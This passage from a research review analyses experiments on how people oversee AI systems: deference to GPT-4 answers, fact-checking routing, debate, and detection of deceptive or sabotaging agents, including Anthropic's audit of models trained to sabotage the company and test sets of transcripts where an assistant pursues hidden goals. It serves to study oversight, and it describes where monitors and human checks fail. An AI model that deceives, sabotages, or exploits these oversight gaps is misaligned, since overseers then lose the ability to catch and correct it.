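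Reading both arguments made participants move less towards the model's answer. They were also more accurate than the other group when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% without the arguments, but the planned test found no significant benefit. Telling some participants about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference either.

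These workers spent about seven minutes on each question and were not allowed to look anything up. The second experiment removed both limits. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's written answer and knew that such answers were usually but not always correct. A randomly chosen half also received six questions from GPT-4 to research as a way of checking its answer.

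The lists did not help. Participants who had them got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those who did not. When GPT-4 was wrong, both groups moved towards its answer equally, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. When GPT-4 was right, the people with the lists moved towards its answer less. The lists were not very good. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. In a first wave of 67 people, those with the lists did slightly worse than those without (72% against 74%). This gap disappeared in a second wave of 39 people, after the researchers revised the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

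Participants stated how likely each option was before they saw GPT-4's answer, after they saw it and again after their research. Worryingly, their average confidence in GPT-4's answer rose at both steps, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. But participants' notes suggest that when many of them found nothing against the answer, they took that as support for it. One reported finding no information "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". A beginner with 20 minutes to research surgery or the law of evidence will often find nothing decisive either way.

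Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores were three times as spread out as those of the group that saw only GPT-4's answer. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. The group without AI was very small and not randomly assigned, but the difference in spread is what we would expect if people who saw GPT-4's answer deferred to it, because weak and strong researchers alike would then score close to the model's 75%.

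### Evidence without a verdict

If seeing an answer biases overseers' later research, one remedy is to show them the AI's sources but not its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity*, the Google DeepMind fact-checking study mentioned earlier, tested this and several alternatives. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and their majority vote was the ground truth.

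The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. They used the most common verdict as its rating and the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence.

In the first wave, 475 online workers rated sentences without help. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time. Their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time according to the main text, or 84.7% according to an appendix. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time overall, but on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human raters. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The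 improvement is small because people decided only 15% of the sentences. It may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result.

In the second wave, the researchers tested what kind of help people should get with the uncertain sentences. They divided a pool of workers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI rater's output. Only search results with selected quotations, shown without any reasoning or verdict, produced a significant gain over no help.

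| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other numbers and was not published.) Reasoning with verdicts helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Raters over-relied on the AI even though the screen warned them that its verdicts could be incorrect. Showing the overall verdict with a confidence score also led to over-reliance, but showing the verdict alone had no statistically clear effect of this kind.

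Whether verdicts are worth showing depends on how often the AI is right, as in Bono's phishing trial. Adding reasoning and verdicts to the quotations gained about 7 points when the AI was right and lost about 19 when it was wrong. If those rates held elsewhere, showing verdicts would be better when the AI was right on more than about 74% of the sentences. Routing makes verdicts less useful, because it sends people the sentences on which the AI is most likely to be wrong. On the sentences where the AI is confident enough for its verdicts to help people, the AI alone does better than people working with its verdicts.

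Paying for accuracy did not remove the over-reliance. The researchers offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right, but raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. With the bonus, the advantage of quotations over no help shrank from 6.0 points to 3.5, which could be due to chance. All nine kinds of help made raters slower.

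The researchers then repeated the quotations condition with 264 raters to collect enough ratings for majority votes. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when these raters handled the uncertain sentences, compared with 89.3% when unaided raters from the first wave did. The quotations may not be the reason for this difference, because the two sets of ratings were collected at different times and the repeat was open to anyone in the pool, including people who had practised in earlier waves.

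Results from a third wave, with about 471 people in each of four conditions, suggest that practice mattered a great deal. The workers came from the same pool but had by then done more fact-checking. Unaided, they got 82.7% of all sentences right, up from 75.1% in the second wave, and 74.1% of the uncertain ones, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer gave them a significant benefit, and showing them reasoning and verdicts with a confidence score lowered their accuracy on the uncertain sentences to 70.0%. Routing still worked, giving an overall accuracy of 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations. Quotations therefore added about 0.2 points overall among these practised raters, down from 2.

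Help that was useful to beginners became useless or harmful to the same pool of workers once they had improved, which may be why the order of the three displays changed. A company that chose an interface after the second wave would have had no reason to test it again. The results also give only overall accuracy, and oversight researchers would need detection rates as well.

### Critics and debates

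Other researchers have kept the AI's arguments but added an AI critic, a model that points out possible flaws in an output and leaves the judgment to a person. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues as early evidence that critics help people with hard tasks. They also describe the longer-term plan behind it, in which people supervise a model with a critic's help and supervise the critic in the same way. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues presented CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code written by language models. According to the summary in *Human-AI Complementarity*, CriticGPT outperformed individual humans, but humans working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Keeping a person involved would therefore need a reason other than performance on that measure, such as distrust of the critic.

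In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Its proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Experimenters usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for the right answer only half the time.

Early results with human judges depended on what the debaters knew. Two studies from 2022, described in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), found that short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. That setting suits debate because the debaters can quote passages at each other. The result is weaker evidence about questions where the judge can see the relevant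 material but lacks the expertise to assess it.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate helps people judge claims about COVID-19, on which they already had opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim and took questions from the judge. In another 448, a single copy argued for its assigned side. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after sessions with a single copy. Judges with mainstream views were 15 points more accurate after debates than after single-copy sessions. Among sceptics the difference was 5 points, which could be due to chance.

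Much of that lead comes from how often the adviser was wrong. The figures that Rahman and colleagues report imply that judges were right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. Judges who started out right changed their minds about half the time when the adviser argued the opposite. If the adviser were right in 80% of cases, judges would be right about 75% of the time at the same two rates, which is more often than after debate. An adviser that was right about 70% of the time would do as well as debate. Judges might trust an adviser more if they knew it was good, so the real figure could differ.

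Recchia and colleagues raise the same difficulty. They knew of no public test in which human judges did better with one of these methods than with a leading model that argues for its own answer. Such a model, which is usually right, is an overseer's realistic alternative to debate. The standard comparison shows how judges do against an adviser that argues without regard to the truth, but not whether debate would improve on the assistant an organization already has.

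The Google DeepMind researchers also tried a one-turn debate, in which raters saw two complete analyses with opposite verdicts. Accuracy was 64.9%, against 67.3% for unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they also did not benefit when its own verdict was right. They may have ignored the analyses because the screen showed twice as much text as in any other condition. The model had not been trained to argue both sides, so this was a weak version of debate.

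Carro and colleagues used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and recruited 507 people online, assigning each to only one condition. Judges chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

The rise in accuracy after debate is statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit of debate. The judges in that group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the gain could have occurred because their starting score was low by chance. The published percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, so the final 9-point gap between the groups could easily be chance. Combining several judges' answers, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy after debate to 65.3%. Letting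 judges discuss a debate among themselves did not improve accuracy.

Carro and colleagues also gave the questions to AI judges. Before reading any debate, GPT-5.2 chose the true statement 85% of the time, 27 points more often than people did after a debate. Someone who only wanted correct answers to these questions would therefore ask the model. But debate is meant for cases in which nobody can simply trust a model's answer, which is why the human results matter. So far they suggest that people can learn something from a debate between strong models, but not yet enough to judge well.

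### What online workers can stand in for

In these experiments, the AI was wrong often enough to show how people respond to its errors. It was wrong on a quarter of the questions that Recchia and colleagues used, on about two-fifths of DeepMind's uncertain sentences and in half of the adviser sessions that Rahman and colleagues ran. When the AI gave or argued for the wrong answer, participants' accuracy was fairly similar across the three experiments. They were right 37.5% of the time in the first, about 45% in the second and 37% in the third.

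Those percentages should not be applied to professional overseers. The high frequency of failures probably makes them too optimistic, as in prepared-case trials. Expertise has the opposite effect, since a lawyer would not need 20 minutes of searching to see what is wrong with an answer about hearsay. Individual differences were also large. In the earliest experiment, the two best performers were so good that the researchers removed them. Years of training could also change which display is best, since a few days of practice can.

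A more common complaint about online workers is that they lack motivation, and it has some basis, since at least one of the freelancers Recchia and colleagues hired passed the work on to somebody else. But if carelessness were the main cause of over-reliance, bonuses should have reduced it, and in the DeepMind study they did not. Bonuses cannot, however, reproduce responsibility for the outcome.

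The items in these experiments represent oversight work less broadly than the participants do. Nearly all are self-contained questions or sentences with two possible verdicts, on which the AI was mistaken or had been told to argue a side. Experiments on detecting deception and on faulty actions by agents have begun to widen the range. Most of the models are also old. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself when participants pressed it, and a method that relies on such contradictions may already be much less useful.

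Sandwiching is limited by its need for experts who know more than the model. The DeepMind researchers expect reliable labels to become harder to collect as models improve, and they suspect that for some subjects, such as moral reasoning, there may already be no good way to get them. Once a model is as good as the experts, the experimenter can't tell which of them is wrong when they disagree, and so is in the same position as the participants.

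## Experiments on detecting deception and faulty agent actions

Researchers who instruct a model to deceive, or who plant a defect in an agent's work, know what an overseer should find. They don't need an expert to tell them, which avoids the main limitation of sandwiching. But the deception is staged, and a model that deceives on instruction may be easier or harder to catch than one that deceives unprompted.

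### Nine test sets, three of them about deception

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether routing, which had helped in the DeepMind fact-checking study, also works for other kinds of oversight. They assembled 1,886 items from nine existing sources, covering specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. More than 420 online workers answered the items, and each item received at least three answers. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer as its verdict. They dropped one source from the routing tests because the model got 98% of its items right. They tuned the routing rules on 40% of the remaining items and tested them on the other 952.

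The AI was right on 68.9% of those items and the majority of human raters on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four items. The researchers estimated that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78%. The best rules achieved about a twentieth of that possible gain. They left at least 93% of items to the AI, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which of its answers were wrong.

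The three deception sets consist of transcripts, and raters answered one question about each: is the AI assistant's behaviour suspicious?

| Test set | What the AI in the transcript may be doing | Share deceptive | People right (majority) | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | Tutoring a user while pursuing another goal | 64% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies | Defending false answers | 67% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
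| SHADE-Arena | Carrying out a harmful task alongside its assigned one | 67% | 42.2% | 57.8% |

Someone who called every transcript suspicious would have been right about two-thirds of the time, more often than either people or the AI on SHADE-Arena. Xu and colleagues report only accuracy for these sets, which is not very informative here. If the SHADE-Arena test items had the same mix of suspicious and innocent transcripts as the full set, a score of 42% could reflect any detection rate from 14% to 63%, depending on how many innocent transcripts people got right. The ground truth is also questionable. A SHADE-Arena transcript counted as innocent if the agent completed its assigned task but not the harmful one, so a rater could lose a point for noticing a failed attempt at sabotage.

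Human and AI errors overlapped less on Hidden Agenda and SHADE-Arena than on most of the other sets. In Hidden Agenda, people tended to catch social manipulation, while the AI tended to catch technical threats. On SHADE-Arena, the two disagreed on about 60% of the transcripts. These sets look like a good opportunity for routing, but the AI's confidence did not help with it. Given one deception transcript that the AI judged correctly and one that it judged wrongly, there was about a 50% chance that it was more confident about the correct one, compared with about 80% in a sample of items from all the sources used for routing. Rescaling the confidence scores cannot fix this, because the right and wrong answers are mixed together in the confidence ranking.

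### Two kinds of help on the hardest items

The researchers tested AI assistance only on a subset of 191 items, chosen because the AI was least confident about them. They used 122 of these for the final comparison, and only 17 of the 122 were about deception.

One group of 46 workers saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Individually, they were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people without this help and 37.7% for the AI alone. Most of the improvement came from items the AI got right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items the AI got wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this pattern as over-reliance, but the assisted workers did no worse than people without help on the items the AI got wrong.

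The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited a separate group for each kind of help and describe no random assignment among the groups. The "unassisted" workers could also search the internet and use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely exclusively on AI.

The published percentages imply that the majority vote was right on 9 of the 17 deception items without help and on 13 when raters saw the assisting AI's two likeliest answers. The assisting AI alone was right on 14. Because the two likeliest answers to a yes-or-no question are yes and no, these raters were in effect reading a short case for each side. In every deception item where a correct suggestion changed the majority vote from wrong to right, the AI in the transcript was deceptive. The help may have raised the detection rate, but there are far too few items to tell how it affected false alarms.

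Subtask delegation, the other kind of help, scored 0% on all three deception sets. In this method, GPT-5-mini split each item into about nine smaller questions, answered those on which it reported high confidence, passed the rest to a person, and combined all the answers into a final one. It raised people's accuracy from 45% to 55% on questions that required looking up several separate facts. It failed on deception because the model split up the topic of the conversation instead of the question about it. For example, the model turned a transcript in which a tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link into ten questions about gardening, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

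People had almost no chance to correct this, because the model passed them only 4% of the smaller questions on Hidden Agenda and 2% on SHADE-Arena. The score of zero is also odd, because a system that always answered "not suspicious" would still be right about innocent transcripts. Either all 17 transcripts were deceptive, or the final answers did not address the question. The result is a reason for caution about this way of splitting tasks, but it shows little about how well people detect deception when given better questions.

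### Advice from a lie detector

*RogueAI* (2026) provides some evidence on how well people detect deception without help. In a three-day pilot in Italy, members of the public played a game in which they questioned an AI that might be deceiving them. Across 415 completed sessions, players judged correctly 56.6% of the time. The deceptive AI's replies were shorter, more hedged and less helpful, but players did not use these differences. A detection tool might use them, at least until someone trained a model to avoid them.

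*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) tested how people treat an AI lie detector's verdicts on statements written by humans. Its 373 participants each judged ten written accounts of events such as a car accident or a missed deadline. Half the accounts contained lies. Beside each account, participants saw a verdict from a supposed lie-detection algorithm, on a scale from certain lie to certain truth. The algorithm did not exist, and the researchers generated its verdicts from the known answers, making them right 89% of the time for one randomly chosen group and 54% for the other.

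Both the people and the algorithm were scored by the area under the curve, the chance that a truthful account gets a more truthful rating than a deceptive one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the scores are not percentages of correct answers.

| | Algorithm alone | People with its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate algorithm (right 89% of the time) | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Inaccurate algorithm (right 54% of the time) | 0.54 | 0.57 |

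Every group received advice, but the second group's algorithm was right only 54% of the time, so its advice provided almost no information. That group is therefore a reasonable stand-in for unassisted people, who perform close to chance in earlier research on lie detection. By that comparison, good advice helped a great deal, though people still failed to benefit from much of it.

They did so mostly by rejecting accusations. When the accurate algorithm called an account a lie, participants' ratings were on average 17 points (on a 100-point scale) closer to "truthful" than its verdict. When it called an account truthful, their ratings were only 3 points off in the other direction. The gap also widened as the accusations became more confident. Cautious ratings explain part of this, since they are furthest from the most extreme verdicts, but not all of it, because the gap did not grow in the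 same way for confident verdicts of "truthful".

The experiment gave people a better chance of improving on the algorithm's verdicts than most real tools would, because the algorithm's errors fell at random and were no more likely on accounts that people also found hard. It was less realistic in that the algorithm's confidence was also random, so a high-confidence verdict was no more likely to be right than a low-confidence one. Participants also had nothing to gain from being accurate.

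The reluctance to accuse may not carry over to AI systems. Loconte and colleagues explain it partly by people's habit of assuming honesty and partly by the social consequences of calling someone a liar. They also found that people who rated their own lie-detecting ability above the algorithm's departed further from its verdicts. An overseer who accuses a coding agent doesn't face the social consequences of accusing a person, although stopping the agent's work may annoy colleagues. Overseers can also inspect an agent's logs and files, whereas these participants had only a paragraph of text. However, a model may have learned to produce statements that a deception detector passes, while the people who wrote these accounts were not trying to fool any algorithm.

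### Warnings about compromised agents

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, randomized the kind of warning people saw while working with an AI agent. They gave 303 online participants three tasks each, such as choosing the best job candidate from a set of CVs. In every task, the researchers had compromised the agent so that it acted against the user's interests. Afterwards they asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

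| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| One disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the user at suspicious output | 25.0% |

The share who could also say correctly what had gone wrong rose from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the alert. Even with the alert, people reported nothing unusual in about three-quarters of responses. The alert worked best where the output was easy to check. In two such tasks, the share noticing a problem rose from under 10% to 40% and 50%, but reached only 15% in tasks that involved checking travel options or emails.

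Every group received a warning, but only 24% of people in the disclaimer group remembered seeing it, so that group may be close to a true control. A more serious problem is that every task was compromised. The experiment therefore could not measure false alarms, and a warning that made people suspicious of everything would have looked just as successful. The experiment also counted people who answered "unsure" as having noticed. Their answers came from a questionnaire after the work was over, so they do not measure whether anyone would have stopped the agent.

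The group sizes are also unclear. Li and colleagues give them as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. Only the second set fits their overall figure of 14.1% noticing a problem. Assigning people with equal probability would almost never produce such unequal groups, so the researchers may have recruited some groups separately. With only 60 people each, the reminder and alert groups could easily differ by chance.

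Participants who missed the problem often reported trusting agents more after seeing reminders or alerts, and some said the warnings made the system feel safer. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a two-week study of a browser extension that flagged risky chatbot behaviour to 45 frequent users. Nearly all reported greater awareness of possible harms, but the measured changes in their trust and behaviour were mixed.

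### Checking an agent's record of its steps

An honest but fallible agent poses a different problem because its record contains the evidence of its mistakes, which the overseer has to find. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied this problem with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

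In the first study, people ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Participants and the agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In six of them, the agent had estimated a price it could not find, and only three of the six participants noticed. The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the difference may not be due to the format. But people who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's procedure looked sensible.

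Only the third study was a controlled comparison. Each participant judged four answers with the standard record and four with a new display that added the list of requirements and assumptions, linked to the relevant evidence. Half the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the standard record and 77% with the new display. Readers can calculate the underlying counts from the published averages.

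| | Standard record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The detection rate was the same, 54%, and the small rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People were faster when they caught an error, but more confident when they missed one. The study had so few participants that both differences are very uncertain, and it could not have ruled out a moderate increase or decrease in detection.

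The researchers prepared the new display by hand, so the study tested a design and not a working AI assistant. The display was based on the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick beside any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met. The researchers suggest that these ticks may have contributed to people's higher confidence. An assistant that summarizes an agent's record without checking it independently would have the same fault.

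### Where checking breaks down

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a defect the check missed. Participants knew the check covered only basic functions.

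Participants had little trouble recognizing the defects that the check exposed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect.

| Stage reached | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required check | 65 |
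| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects without going through these stages. Of the 43 failures, 29 happened because the person never tested anything specific to the task and instead did things like rerun the supplied example or ask the agent to check its own work. Only nine happened because the person misread the evidence or failed to repair a defect they had recognized. An assistant that proposed specific things to test would address the most common cause of failure, although the study did not try one. It would have to propose good tests, though, since the research questions GPT-4 suggested in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues did not help.

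The success rate on silent defects rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Participants had seen their results in between, so feedback may have helped. They may also have improved through practice, or because they realized the tasks contained traps, as one participant mentioned. Their confidence barely changed. Success ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the average would have been quite different with another set of defects.

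Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This difference would matter to overseers of reliable agents, who see many correct outputs between failures, if it held up. But the second figure comes from only six people, and overall success was about the same before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

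### One auditor, five models

The most encouraging result comes from an exercise with an expert overseer. Anthropic audits its new models before release, partly to check whether they would sabotage the company's work. To test this process, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic and prepared two benign ones for comparison (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). An AI auditing agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, scored them and wrote a report on each model. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

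Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model. The agent's overall reports and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but it left those flags out when it summarized thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other kinds of bad behaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

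This division of labour is almost the reverse of subtask delegation, in which the AI decided what to ask and combined the answers while people filled in a few gaps. Here, the AI narrowed down the material, and the human controlled the question and made the final judgment from the original evidence. That may be why it worked, but a single exercise cannot establish this. The auditor was an author of the paper with unusual experience of this exact task, and random guessing would classify all five models correctly about once in 32 attempts.

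The exercise is a case report in which every auditor worked with the agent. The agent's reports provide a rough measure of the AI alone, but without auditors working unassisted, there is no estimate of how much the assistance added. The researchers also had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and in some transcripts the models stated their intention outright. The benign models made the task somewhat harder because they behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. Had they behaved as well as those, the agent's scores alone would have been enough to identify every saboteur.

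## Trials with professionals on prepared cases

The sabotage audit at Anthropic had a single expert overseer, who always worked with the agent's help. A prepared-case trial can recruit dozens or hundreds of professionals and randomly withhold the help from some of them. The trials below mostly involve security analysts, radiologists, physicians, recruiters and teachers. Of these, only the teachers did purely an overseer's job, checking work that an AI had supposedly finished. The others did a familiar task with an AI adviser, so their trials provide indirect evidence about overseeing AI. Among them, the phishing analysts came closest to pure oversight because they decided whether to accept an AI agent's verdict on each email.

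### Inside the phishing trial

Bono's trial, the source of the earlier break-even calculation, began with 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. Bono then randomly divided 167 professional security analysts into three groups, and each analyst sorted a queue of 25 emails.

| Group | Analysts | Order of the queue | What they saw of the agent |
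|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Nothing |
| Aware | 56 | Flagged emails first | Its verdicts and short explanations |
| Blind | 59 | Flagged emails first | Nothing |

The Blind group makes it possible to separate the effect of sorting the queue from the effect of seeing the verdicts.

The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes for analysts to react to. He relabelled malicious emails as harmless and attached an explanation written for a harmless email of the same kind. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation for a genuine one. He created false alarms in a similar way. Each queue contained one malicious email the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email it had supposedly flagged. The other 23 emails, four of them malicious, came with correct verdicts. Pay for good-faith work ranged from $35 to $85, depending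 on speed and accuracy, and a malicious email counted four times as much as a harmless one.

### Where the headline gains come from

Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and that their F1 score was 77% higher. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of stopped emails that really are malicious:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

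Both results assume that the agent makes no errors, as it made none on the 93 emails. They also assume that analysts never see an email the agent has cleared. Microsoft's product works this way, but the analysts in the trial went through all 25 emails. Bono calculated the gains afterwards by combining their decisions on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest.

Together, these assumptions mean that every email the analyst opens is malicious, compared with 11 in 93 in an unfiltered queue, so the filtered queue contains about 8.5 times as many malicious emails per email opened, whatever the analyst does. Bono attributes 83% of the productivity gain to this filtering and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. The gain falls to 3.1 times if the agent's precision and detection rate are both 80% and a fifth of all emails are malicious. For the workflow the analysts actually followed,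 the published averages imply a gain of about 1.1 times. Analysts with the agent took 11% less time over the whole queue than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and caught about the same share of the malicious emails.

The rise in F1 looks less impressive beside the agent working alone.

| | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts without the agent | 42% | 79% | 0.53 |
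| Analysts reviewing the flags of an agent that makes no errors | 100% | 88% | 0.93 |
| The same agent alone | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Analysts reviewing the flags of an 80% agent | 88% | 70% | 0.77 |
| The same agent alone | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |

(The figures for the agents alone follow from Bono's assumptions. His breakdown by type of email, which the break-even calculation used, puts the control group's detection rate slightly higher, at 82% to 83%.)

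Reviewing a perfect agent's flags could only lower its score. With the imperfect agent, the analysts' review raised precision by 8 points but cut detection by 10. For every ten emails the agent flagged, eight malicious and two harmless, the analysts released about one of each kind. On the scale Bono used to pay them, where a malicious email counts four times as much as a harmless one, the review did more harm than good.

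Bono concludes that the analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's flags. The Aware group stopped 54% of the falsely flagged emails, not much more than the 48% the control group stopped without seeing a flag. But each analyst reviewed only one such email, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −13 to +25 percentage points, so the trial could have missed substantial rubber-stamping.

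### Whether to skip what the agent cleared

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails that it had wrongly cleared, while the control group missed 17%. Bono takes this as support for Microsoft's practice of not sending cleared emails to analysts. He argues that analysts tend to agree with the agent about those emails, so having them check takes time and adds little protection.

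This overlooks the option of hiding the AI's verdict from analysts. The result also supports that option, because analysts in the control group caught most of these emails when they had not just read an AI's reasons for thinking them harmless. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 11.88% of them malicious, to an agent whose precision and detection rate are both 80%. The agent clears 881 emails, of which 24 are malicious. The trial's rates imply the following.

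| Treatment of the 881 cleared emails | Malicious emails caught (of 24) | Harmless emails stopped (of 857) | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysts review them and see the verdict | 13 | 120 | 26 |
| Analysts review them without the verdict | 20 | 300 | 35 |

(The hours treat Bono's times per email as minutes. The paper labels them as seconds, which would mean that analysts got through 25 emails in under a minute.)

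A busy team could reasonably skip the cleared emails. A team that hides the verdict catches seven more malicious emails than one that shows it, but also stops 180 more harmless ones. Leaving aside the extra time, that is worthwhile only if missing a phishing email does at least 26 times as much harm as stopping a harmless one, which may well be true if the email steals an administrator's password. The trial's rates may also make reviewing look more effective than it would be here, since fewer than 3% of these cleared emails are malicious, far below the share in the trial's queues.

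The order of the queue may also explain part of the 29-point difference in misses. For the Aware group, the wrongly cleared email always came after the flagged ones, when analysts might have been tired or thought the dangerous part was over. For the control group, it could come anywhere. The Blind group worked in the same order as the Aware group but without seeing verdicts, so its results could help separate the effect of order from that of the verdicts, but Bono does not report how the Blind group did on the wrongly cleared email.

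Analysts who see only flagged emails can correct the agent's false alarms, but they cannot tell if it starts missing more malicious emails. An attacker who finds a wording that the agent clears can keep using it until a victim complains. An overseer who sees only the commands that a monitor flags would have the same problem. A company could keep some protection by giving analysts a random sample of cleared emails without the verdicts, though the sample would have to be large because so few cleared emails are misses.

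### Counting the same evidence twice

The errors in Bono's trial were plainly wrong verdicts. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals can also lose accuracy by combining a reasonable prediction badly with what they already know. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients, with or without the patient's clinical history, and with or without an algorithm's estimates of how likely various conditions were. Most radiologists read X-rays of different patients under each of the four combinations. Another 33, in Vietnam, read X-rays of the same 60 patients under all four, in sessions at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could compare each radiologist's judgments of the same patient across the four combinations.

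No definitive test exists for most of these conditions, so the researchers used the average opinion of five chest specialists as ground truth. By this standard, the algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the algorithm's but, on average, no closer to the specialists' opinion. Radiologists also took 4% longer when they saw the predictions. Seeing the clinical history, which the algorithm did not use, reduced their average error by 4%.

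The average of roughly zero hides gains and losses that cancelled out. Predictions helped when the algorithm was confident that a condition was absent, and hurt when it was unsure. An ideal reasoner would never expect to lose accuracy from extra information, because it could always ignore the information. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for errors in how radiologists updated their beliefs, and the model that best fitted their data has two. One is giving the algorithm too little weight, which they call automation neglect. The other, signal dependence neglect, is treating its prediction as independent evidence, although it comes from the same X-ray that the radiologist has just read. With the estimated weights, the model is

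log-odds after seeing the AI = 0.26 × the AI's evidence + 0.88 × log-odds before.

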